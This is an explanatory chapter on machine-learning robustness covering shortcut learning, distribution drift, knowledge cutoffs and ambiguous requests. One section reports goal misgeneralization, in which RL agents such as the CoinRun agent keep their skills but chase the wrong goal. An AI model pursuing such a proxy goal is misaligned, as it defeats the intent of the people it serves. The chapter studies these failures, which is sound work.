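They call one of them geometric skew. After long training, a linear classifier tends toward the smallest weights that still put every training example a set distance from the boundary. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that these weights grow with the number of images the classifier has to separate by shape, probably because a larger collection contains more odd cases. The background offers a way to keep the weights small. It can take care of the many cows on grass and camels on sand, which leaves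 the shape weights to deal with only the few exceptions. Let $r$ be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. Then the weight on the background satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{background}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

When exceptions are rare, $r$ is small. At $r = 0.04$, the background weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the background makes the classifier misclassify any example that had cleared the boundary by only the required distance. As $r$ approaches 1, the upper limit on the background weight falls to zero and the classifier stops using the background.

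The other cause, statistical skew, comes from how training proceeds. At the start, every example affects the weights about equally. If the background matches the animal in 95% of images, those images raise the background weight and the other 5% lower it, so it quickly becomes large. Once the classifier gets most examples right, the updates become too small to correct the mistake quickly. In the cases that Nagarajan and colleagues analyze, the background's influence relative to the shape's shrinks roughly as $1/\ln t$ with training time $t$. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. More training does help here, but so slowly that a developer would stop long before the shortcut was gone.

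Neural networks showed the same effect. The researchers made a data set in which an added cue matched the label in half the images, then copied the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies don't change the geometry because they add no new images to separate, but networks trained on the enlarged set were more vulnerable when the cue changed. In another test, most photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, and the tint was unrelated to the animal. Accuracy still fell by about 20 points or more when every test image was greenish. A developer who checked only for cues correlated with the label would have missed this problem.

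### Good features, wrong weights

A model that gives wrong answers because of a shortcut may still have learned the better cue. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting land birds and water birds onto photographs of land or water. In the standard version, only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on a mismatched background. The researchers trained networks on versions with different proportions of matching backgrounds, then tested each network on images with backgrounds and on images of the birds against plain grey. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group of images it classified least accurately.

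| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds did very badly on birds against the wrong background. On a plain grey background, it classified birds almost as well as a network trained on balanced data. It had learned the bird features it needed, but its last layer, which weighs the features that earlier layers extract, gave too much weight to the background.

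Kirichenko and colleagues then kept the earlier layers and retrained only the last one, on a small set with balanced backgrounds. Accuracy for the worst group rose 18 points, from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy on the mix of backgrounds found in training fell about four points, from 98.1% to 94.2%. The shortcut had therefore helped a real network in training conditions and hurt it where the background was misleading, the same tradeoff as in the cows and camels example.

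All the Waterbirds networks had been trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have already learned what birds look like. To rule this out, the researchers also trained networks from scratch on two-part pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the researchers could recover the complex cue from the network's features with high accuracy, and often they could even at 100%. They had much less success at 100% with the hardest picture pairs, which combined digits with cars and trucks. The two sets of results are compatible because Shah and colleagues had tested perfect matches and had looked only at the networks' answers. A network may learn little about the better cue when the simpler one always matches the label, but a few exceptions in the training data seem to be enough for it to learn a good deal.

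The effect is milder in ordinary photographs. A network with a last layer fitted to nine broad ImageNet classes classified 92% of objects correctly on black backgrounds and 86% on randomly chosen backgrounds.

### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

Agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers give an agent a numerical reward for its actions, can fail in a way that resembles shortcut learning. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that keep their skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. The paper uses "goal" in a purely behavioral sense, meaning that an agent has a goal if its actions look more like an attempt to maximize some reward than like an arbitrary routine. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent still acts as if it has a goal in the new setting but earns little of the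 reward its developers intended.

Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. During training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually passed the coin and ran to the end. Because the reward was correct in such cases, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this problem from goal misspecification, in which the developer or user gives the system an imperfect proxy for the intended goal.

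Success rates in this game are easy to misread because an agent can run into the coin by accident. According to the paper *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time and a normally trained agent got it 3.63 percentage points more often, which may just reflect greater skill at staying alive. The paper promotes a competing training method, so its comparison may be biased against the normally trained agent. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an agent that can't see the coin, and also found that their own agent missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behavior.

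In another game, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze later faced a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was an error is debatable, since nothing in training had indicated whether color or shape mattered. The fault is clearer in a game where the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need before opening the remaining chests.

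Language models can fail in a similar way. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test of DeepMind's Gopher on arithmetic expressions in which some values could be missing. Gopher was supposed to ask for missing values, but it also asked a needless question when none were missing. One example from a 2021 model doesn't show how common the problem is in current models.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere.

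Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain mathematically why rare exceptions may not be enough. Imagine a mouse in a maze whose cheese is in the top corner in 99% of training mazes. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average compared with one that looks for the cheese. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible score. If it stops within $\varepsilon$ of that score, and the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere is $\alpha$, a corner-seeking mouse can score well enough for training to stop whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. In this setting, more optimization would fix the problem, since a mouse with the best possible score has to find the cheese in the rare mazes too.

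If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, going to the corner and going to the cheese earn exactly the same reward, so the score can't distinguish between them however long training continues. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new conditions.

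## What happens when the data go out of date?

A model that relies on no shortcut can still become less accurate, because the world changes after training ends. These changes can produce every kind of distribution shift. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) examines American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, in which hairstyles, clothing and image quality changed but the right label for each portrait did not (covariate shift). It also examines papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post their work, where the mix of subjects changed over the years (label shift). *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of concept drift from arXiv. The phrase "neural network attack" was once popular mainly in computer security and later became more common in machine learning, so the same words in a title came to indicate a different subject.

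### When a disease becomes rarer

The effect of label shift is easy to calculate. Suppose a test catches 90% of sick people (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). When a clinic introduces it, 10% of patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, the test flags 90 of the 100 sick ones and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so 50% of its alarms are right. Some years later, only 2% of patients have the disease. The test now flags 18 of 20 sick patients and 98 of 980 healthy ones, so about 16% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share $p$ of patients is sick,

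$$P(\text{sick} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

The model has not changed, but the number of sick patients has fallen by four fifths while alarms have fallen only from 180 to 116. As a result, staff spend most of their time on healthy people.

A clinic that knows the new prevalence can correct for this without retraining. The odds of being sick have fallen from 10:90 to 2:98, so the clinic multiplies the old odds after an alarm by about 0.18. If those odds were even, they are now 0.18 to 1, or a 16% chance of being sick. The correction only works if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they may change if the remaining cases are milder or harder to recognize.

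### How fast models decay

The simplest way to measure decay is to train a model on data up to a certain date and test it on later data. But a drop in accuracy may only mean that the later data are harder. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) avoids this problem by keeping the test period fixed and varying the period of the training data.

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, did something similar for language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. They trained one model on articles up to September 2017, and another of the same design on the same amount of text, including articles from 2018 and 2019. They then tested both on 24,000 other articles from those two years. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better models. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had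 to choose among 20 equally likely words.

The older model's perplexity was 6% higher than the comparison model's on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. It also did worse the further the test month was from its training period. The three percentages don't show which kind of text changes fastest, because the comparison models were trained on different proportions of text from the test period. The proportion was 6% for the first news collection and 35% for the larger one.

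The older model did worst on names and numbers, and its performance declined faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. Its perplexity was about 110 for words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok", compared with 22 for all words. That figure fell to 76 when the word had already appeared in the part of the article still in the model's context, because the model could copy it.

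The researchers also trained a model that was 60% larger. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower and it kept an advantage on later text, but they found no significant difference in how fast the two models' performance declined. By late 2019, the smaller model with recent data did better than the larger one without it.

Yao and colleagues measured decay on six tasks by training models on earlier years and testing them on later ones.

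| Task | Score in the training period | Score in later years | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of a student from a yearbook portrait | 98.0% | 79.5% | 18.5 |
| Death in hospital (AUC × 100) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% | 11.7 |
| News category from a headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 9.0 |
| Subject of a scientific paper from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% | 7.8 |
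| Land use from a satellite image | 58.1% | 54.1% | 4.0 |

These figures can't show how common decay is, because Yao and colleagues chose only data sets on which performance dropped substantially. Some are also imprecise, such as the later score for hospital deaths, which had a standard deviation of nine points across three training runs. Decay isn't always steady. Models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on those from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. The researchers compared 13 training methods, including several designed to cope with changing data, and none was consistently more robust than ordinary training.

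In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model on 32 data sets covering hospital delays, flight delays, weather and share prices. They required that the data contain no abrupt changes and that the models fit well at first. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date. Performance worsened as the models aged in 91% of the 128 pairs of model type and data set. That figure doesn't measure how much performance worsened, and some models' errors barely changed for several years. On one data set, a neural network stayed accurate for a year and then failed abruptly, while a linear regression stayed accurate throughout.

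Vela and colleagues conclude that model ageing is a distinct phenomenon, which changes in the data can trigger but not fully explain. This goes further than their evidence, because later data would be no harder for the model than earlier data if nothing relevant had changed. They do show that visible changes in the data are a poor guide to which models will fail, which is a problem for anyone who monitors a system by watching its data.

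Holzinger and Colletti compared 21 image models on the yearbook portraits. They retrained each model on all data up to a series of dates and tested it on later years. The best convolutional networks, which analyze an image by combining information from small regions, scored about 93% on the period they had trained through but nearly 14 points lower on later years. The simplest network scored 69% on the period it had trained through and seven points lower on later years. The researchers conclude that the features that make a model accurate in its own period are the first to become unreliable.

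The results support a weaker claim, that the more accurate models lost more accuracy over time but were not generally worse afterward. Averaged over later years, the convolutional networks still scored 79% and the simplest network 62%. In the most distant years, however, the convolutional networks lost their lead and every model performed close to chance. The designs also differed in size, and smaller versions of a design tended to decay less, so it is unclear how much of the difference in decay came from the design itself.

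On scientific papers, most of the models lost only about three points of AUC from a starting score of 97 to 98. Yao and colleagues had found a clear decline on papers from the same website, but their models had to choose among 172 subjects using only the title, while the models here had to recognize only seven subjects and could also use the abstract. Yao and colleagues also measured accuracy rather than AUC, so the two declines aren't directly comparable.

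Language models go out of date faster on some subjects than on others. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, updated models month by month on 114 snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024. They compared each one with a reference model trained on the whole period at once, to correct for some months being harder to predict than others. On documentation for PyTorch, a programming library, a model updated only on each new month's data roughly matched the reference for the current month, but its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was about 19% higher for later months. On questions and answers about mathematics, its perplexity was 3% higher than the reference's for the current month and only 1% higher for later months, so the model hardly went out of date.

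Some other systems become useless within a year, while others stay usable for much longer. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier for questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. Its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks, which is worse than guessing. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares models that predict suicide risk with freshly trained ones. After eight years, two existing methods had lost more than 17% of their AUC, while the paper's own method had lost about 8%. Another method lost only 5%, but mainly because it was less accurate to begin with.

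### Sudden changes

Sudden changes caused some of the best-known failures, but both Yao and colleagues and Vela and colleagues left them out. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from people's Google searches. The method worked very well in 2008, but in 2013 it predicted double the actual incidence, which Yao and colleagues mention but don't explain. One plausible reason is that healthy people also search for flu when the news is full of it. If 1,000 searches used to mean 100 cases and alarming headlines double the number of searches, the estimate doubles even though nobody else has fallen ill. This would be concept drift, because the same number of searches now corresponds to fewer cases.

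The COVID-19 pandemic also brought abrupt changes. Within weeks, the mix of patients scored by Epic's sepsis model was different. Zillow's forecasts of house prices failed in the same period. Regular retraining helps little at the start of a sudden change, because there are no data yet from the new conditions.

### Knowledge cutoffs

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the latest date in its training data. After this date, its knowledge stays fixed unless someone updates it or gives it new text. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked a version of Llama 2, a Meta model with a September 2022 cutoff, who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. It named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique. Tuchel had left the club in December 2020, so the answer was already wrong at the cutoff.

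A model's knowledge seems to fade before its training cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that all the models tested, including GPT-5, were less accurate on more recent medical guidelines. The decline was roughly linear, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. A likely reason is that people go on writing about a fact for years, so the newest facts appear in few training documents. Li and colleagues found some support for this explanation, as their models often did best on a given month's Wikipedia facts only after training on web pages collected years later.

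Models usually perform much worse on events after their training cutoff. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) tested a small version of Llama 3.1, whose cutoff was December 2023, on a benchmark covering events from January 2024 onward. Without any help, the model scored 46% on questions classed as historical but between 1% and 11% on three groups classed as contemporary. The groups may differ in difficulty, so the cutoff may not account for the whole gap.

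A search tool can fix much of this by giving the model current text. Lazaridou and colleagues gave two models news articles from 2009 and asked questions about them. One model had trained on text up to the end of 2008 and the other up to the end of 2009, but they scored exactly the same. When the researchers instead asked models to name government officials in 2019 from memory, models whose training data ended earlier were substantially less accurate.

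### When sources conflict

Search results often include both old and new pages, and the model has to work out which one applies. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two versions of the same Wikipedia page. One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on July 16, 2025. The older version of his page named the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one named the Boston Bruins. Each version came with the date editors had last revised it and the date someone had supposedly downloaded it. Only the revision date should matter, because downloading an old page doesn't update it.

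The researchers then swapped the download dates, so that the older version had July 16, the date in the question, and the newer version had July 17. The texts and revision dates stayed the same. Across 595 pages, the swap lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 percentage points in five models with publicly available weights. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, fell from 77% to 28%. The models mostly switched to the outdated answer, and an instruction not to choose by download date barely helped.

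Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the loss in accuracy, from 30 points to 11 for another model in the Qwen series. The swap lowered the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by at most about two points on 128 pages, which may be chance. Both models still depended on the sources. Without the sources, they matched the expected answer on only 22% and 8% of the questions, respectively, although this measure counts some correct answers as wrong because of their wording.

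The experiment does not show how often search tools fail in practice, because the researchers assigned the download dates themselves. The effect mostly disappeared when both dates were months away from the date in the question. But the models had some difficulty even without download dates. When Oh and colleagues asked about the earlier date, a simple program that removed the version written after that date raised the five models' accuracy by 15 to 31 points.

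### Stale records

A model can give an outdated answer because the rule it learned no longer holds, even when the facts it receives are current. Retraining can help with that. A model whose rule is still sound can also give an outdated answer if the record it consults is old, and then someone has to correct the record.

Military investigators linked the missile strike on a school in Minab to a database entry that appears to have been out of date. According to Santoro, the school had long been separate from the neighboring military compound, whose security posts had been gone for years. He doesn't establish that an AI system selected the school or even read the entry, but his argument about faulty information doesn't depend on AI having done either.

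Ordinary testing can miss outdated records. If a developer takes the answer key from the same database that contains those records, a model that repeats one is marked correct.

### Monitoring and retraining

The most direct way to detect decay is to keep comparing a model's predictions with actual outcomes, but these may not be known for months. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the examples of fraud, which a bank may confirm only after an investigation, and loans, which may default long after the lending decision. Engineers therefore often use drift monitoring, in which they watch the inputs and raise an alert when these start to look different from the training data.

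An alert shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether the model has become less accurate. The change may affect a feature that the model hardly uses, or move cases into a range where it does well. A model can also become less accurate without triggering an alert. When fashions change, the photographs may look the same as before while the correct labels differ, so a monitor that checks only the photographs won't detect the change.

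The same change in the inputs can also have different causes. Leest and colleagues describe a music streaming service whose model predicts which users will cancel their subscriptions. If recorded listening falls, users may be listening less, and more of them are then likely to cancel. But their behavior may not have changed, because the drop could also occur if the software that matches users with their listening records failed and filled the gaps with zeros.

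The researchers simulated both causes and measured the change in the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of cancellations it catches. The score changed by 0.12 on average when users listened less and by 0.09 when the matching failed. When both happened at once, it changed by only 0.06, perhaps because the two effects partly cancelled out. Methods that estimate accuracy without known outcomes rely on an assumption about which kind of change occurred, and their estimates can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

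The right response also depends on the cause. Retraining makes sense if users have changed, but if the matching software has failed, engineers should repair it. Retraining on the faulty data would teach the model that zero listening is a poor predictor of who will cancel, and its predictions would then be wrong once the data were correct again.

Retraining often works when the world really has changed. The AUC of the Stack Exchange classifier jumped after each quarterly retraining and stayed much more stable over the year. But a fixed schedule isn't always best. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares policies on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. Updating the model only when its measured performance and drift signals indicated a need kept reliability steadier than retraining at regular intervals, at a much lower cost.

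Updating a model on new data can also do harm, because the model may forget what it learned from old data. Lazaridou and colleagues found that continual updates improved their model's predictions of new articles but made it much worse on old ones. Forgetting can even hurt performance on future data, if that data resembles older data as much as recent data. When Yao and colleagues updated models one period at a time instead of training on all periods together, accuracy on later scientific papers rose from 46% to 50%, but accuracy on later satellite images fell from 54% to 44%.

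The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old data into each update. Li and colleagues found that on general web text, making half of each update old data and gradually shrinking the training steps nearly matched retraining from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. But the right amount of old data depends on the subject. When they gave every past month an equal share, their model improved on current mathematics questions, from 3% above the reference perplexity to about 2% below it. On current PyTorch documentation, it worsened from level with the reference to 13% above it, because much of the old data dated from before PyTorch existed.

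## What happens when an input has more than one reasonable reading?

Suppose that 60% of informed people would answer A to an input and 40% would answer B. If each test label comes from one of these people at random, a model gets the highest accuracy by always answering A, which is right 60% of the time. A model that matched the split, answering A in 60% of such cases and B in 40%, would be right only 52% of the time.

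Accuracy depends only on a model's top answer, but most classifiers also give each answer a probability. Log loss takes these probabilities into account. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so a confident mistake costs a lot. For a model that reports 60% for A and 40% for B, the expected log loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.67$$

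and for one that reports 99% and 1%, it is

$$-0.6\ln 0.99 - 0.4\ln 0.01 \approx 1.85$$

Both models have an accuracy of 60%, so a developer who compares only accuracy can't tell which of them has lost the second answer.

Developers usually train classifiers on log loss, which should favor the model that reports 60/40 over the one that reports 99/1, but only if the training labels preserve the disagreement. Standard image collections discard it by storing a single label per picture, either the most common answer or the choice of the people who built the collection. If every input of this kind has the label A, the 60/40 model has a log loss of 0.51 and the 99/1 model has a log loss of 0.01, so training pushes a model toward certainty.

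### Training on human disagreement

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when labels keep people's disagreement. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, deer and truck, and paid 2,571 people to sort 200 pictures each. They showed an obvious picture after every 20 and excluded the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. This left 511,400 judgments on 10,000 pictures, about 51 per picture. The resulting data set, CIFAR-10H, records the share of people who chose each category for each picture.

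The researchers trained eight network designs on these shares and, for comparison, on the usual single labels. They then tested the networks on pictures increasingly unlike the training data. The most distant set, ImageNet-Far, contained related animals and objects, such as gazelles for "deer" and zebras for "horse".

| Test pictures | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, human shares | Log loss, single labels | Log loss, human shares |
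|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Training on human shares improved accuracy for every design on every test set. It helped more on the distant pictures, but only by two points. Accuracy still fell by about 33 points between the two sets, compared with 34 for networks trained on single labels. Networks trained on human shares were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right, which is why log loss improved more than accuracy. Some of the "errors" on ImageNet-Far are debatable, since an informed person might refuse to call a zebra a horse.

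To test whether any method that makes labels less absolute would work as well, Peterson and colleagues compared human shares with mixup, a method that blends pairs of pictures and their labels. For a network design called VGG, the loss measured against human answers was 0.54 after fine-tuning on single labels, 0.47 with mixup and 0.34 with human shares. It was 0.35 with individual labels drawn at random from the human answers, so a developer may get nearly the whole benefit just by not replacing people's answers with a majority vote. The main expense is collecting about 50 answers per picture.

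### Sentences with two meanings

People can disagree about what a sentence means because the sentence itself is ambiguous. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. About 35% of the pairs are ambiguous. One pair is "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple". Of nine people who had to choose a single label, four chose "contradiction" and five chose "neither". When the researchers changed the first sentence to say that the two were married to each other, all nine chose "contradiction".

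Across the ambiguous pairs, this rewriting raised agreement from 0.12 to 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People also accepted 97% of the correct alternative readings when they saw them. Most of the disagreement therefore came from wording that had two meanings, and a majority vote would have hidden this.

Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to write out each reading of an ambiguous sentence and give the label that went with it. Human judges accepted its answers for 32% of a sample of 50 examples, compared with about 90% for the data set's own rewrites. GPT-4 also contradicted itself on 76% of pairs of readings, agreeing that the sentence might mean either one, that it could only mean the first, and that it could only mean the second. Its failure rate is now of historical interest, as GPT-4 is several generations old. Later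 tests mostly use longer tasks in which the user leaves something out.

### Details that arrive later

A request that leaves out a detail is ambiguous until the user supplies it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages supply the rest. The first message has no single right answer, but after the last one the model can work out that Jay needs five hours.

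The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents. Another language model simulated the user, and each model attempted each instruction ten times. Scores were on average 39% lower than with complete instructions (the paper's overview figure gives 35%). GPT-4.1's score on database queries fell from 93 to 46. More capable models lost about as much as weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its original score, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%. When the models received all the pieces of an instruction in one message, they kept 95% of their original scores on average, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

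Much of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts scored 16% lower than with complete instructions, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues found that models often filled in missing details themselves, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it too much.

One of their follow-up experiments supports this explanation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 91 when it received all the pieces in a single message and 59 when they arrived one by one. When the simulated user also restated everything in a final message, it scored 77. The model then had the same information as in the single-message version, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation, which included its own wrong guesses.

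These conversations were artificial in that the simulated user revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message, whereas real people often give several details at once. But in a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages also produced the effect. The set-up made the task easier in some ways, because the user eventually supplied all the information and a conversation counted as a success as soon as any attempt was right.

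Later work has confirmed that AI systems perform worse in long conversations, but it is less clear how much of this comes from ambiguity. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied a similar method to 750 questions that require combining several facts from documents. For some systems, much of the loss in performance occurred when the researchers rewrote the question as a list of clues, before they spread the clues over several messages.

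*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) studied users who revise a detail or change what they are asking for. Accuracy fell by up to about 30% relative to its level with single-message requests. DeepSeek V3.2 had one of the largest drops, on database queries. On software repairs, several agents, including GPT-5.1, used up all 100 of their allowed tool calls. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compared clarified, rejected and revised requests with equivalent single messages, and found losses that can persist or grow as the dialogue gets longer.

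Two further tests compare opening questions with follow-ups, which is weaker evidence because the follow-ups may simply be harder. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up. The older GPT-4o fell about half as much, from 58.2 to 50.2. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups. The paper warns that its automated judge did not see all the evidence from earlier in the dialogue, which could have made some correct answers look unsupported.

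### Agents that don't ask

An assistant that lacks a detail can ask for it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether coding agents do this and whether it helps. They had GPT-4o write vague summaries of 500 bug reports that human reviewers had judged complete enough to act on. Agents then tried to fix each bug with the full report, with the summary alone, or with the summary and a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions.

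When the researchers required agents to ask questions, all of them fixed more faults than with the summary alone, by up to 74%. None did as well as with full reports. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because real vague reports tend to keep more technical detail than these summaries did, and real users may be less cooperative than the simulated user, which could also tell agents which files to change.

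In a second experiment, the agents had to decide whether to ask. Each received either a full report or a summary. In one version, the instructions just mentioned that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and in another they stressed that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Failed to ask when needed, neutral prompt | Asked needlessly, neutral prompt | Failed to ask when needed, strong prompt | Asked needlessly, strong prompt |
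|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama ask more often, whether or not they needed to. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved both at asking when it needed to and at not asking when it didn't. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it is about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at fixing fully described faults. A model that is good at a task evidently won't always detect when the task's description is incomplete.

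Some later models also seldom ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each 100 times on office tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a collection of long tasks with details removed. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came on average 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By then, an agent may have done a lot of work based on a guess.

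An agent can sometimes find a missing detail without asking. *iPrefBench* (2026) therefore distinguishes between details that mobile phone agents could infer from the user's history and details that only the user knows. The best agent obtained just 44.3% of the details in the second group.

### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose a wrong guess costs 10, in money or minutes, and the guess is wrong 40% of the time. Guessing then costs 4 on average. If the user's answer would settle the matter, a question is worth asking as long as it costs less than 4. In general, with $p$ for the chance of a wrong guess, $L$ for its cost and $c$ for the cost of asking, the rule is to ask when

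$$c < pL$$

A question is worth less if its answer may leave some doubt. If the agent's error rate would fall from 40% to only 10% after asking, then asking saves (0.4 − 0.1) × 10 = 3, so the question should cost less than 3.

The rule works only if the agent's estimate of $p$ is roughly calibrated. Suppose asking a question incurs a loss of 1 for the two models from the start of this section. The model that outputs 60/40 should ask, because its estimate implies an expected loss of 4 from guessing, while the model that outputs 99/1 should guess, because its estimate implies a loss of only 0.1. The two models are equally accurate, but the overconfident one loses 3 more per case on average.

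The usual way of grading models makes this worse. Many tests give one point for a correct first reply and nothing for anything else. A guess that is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 on average, while a clarifying question scores zero, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher than asking. If the grader answered the question, allowed a second reply and subtracted 0.1 for the interruption, asking and then replying correctly would score 0.9. Optimizing for first-reply accuracy rewards the model for never asking, even when asking would be more useful. The same incentive applies to questions that have no answer, where declining scores zero.

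This may explain why agents ask so few questions, but the tests above don't prove it. They compared finished models that differ in many ways, rather than copies of one model trained with and without credit for asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that training overemphasizes completing tasks, and they recommend training models specifically to handle incomplete requests.

Grading can be unfair even in longer tasks. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for different kinds of user, describes a user who wanted a fixed price before the agent sent an offer to hire someone. The agent paused as instructed, and the automatic checker gave it zero because it had not sent the offer. The user, who still wanted to hire the person, gave it 2 out of 5. Another agent that paused in a similar way got 5 out of 5, so user ratings don't show what the agent should have done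 either.

Asking users more questions doesn't always improve an agent's results. When *PersonaCUABench* required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question per task, the agent's completion score did not clearly improve in any of four task groups. The changes ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of about 1, and chance could explain all of them. The agent also needed 6 to 13 more steps on average. In *iPrefBench*, adding a separate phase for questions raised success rates, but a larger share of the questions were unnecessary.

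How tiring a question is depends on how worthwhile it is, as well as how long it takes to read. For *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators usually found the one whose questions were less worthwhile more tiring. When the numbers differed, they found the conversation with more questions more tiring overall in only 62.5% of their answers. Limiting the number of questions is therefore a crude way to avoid tiring users.

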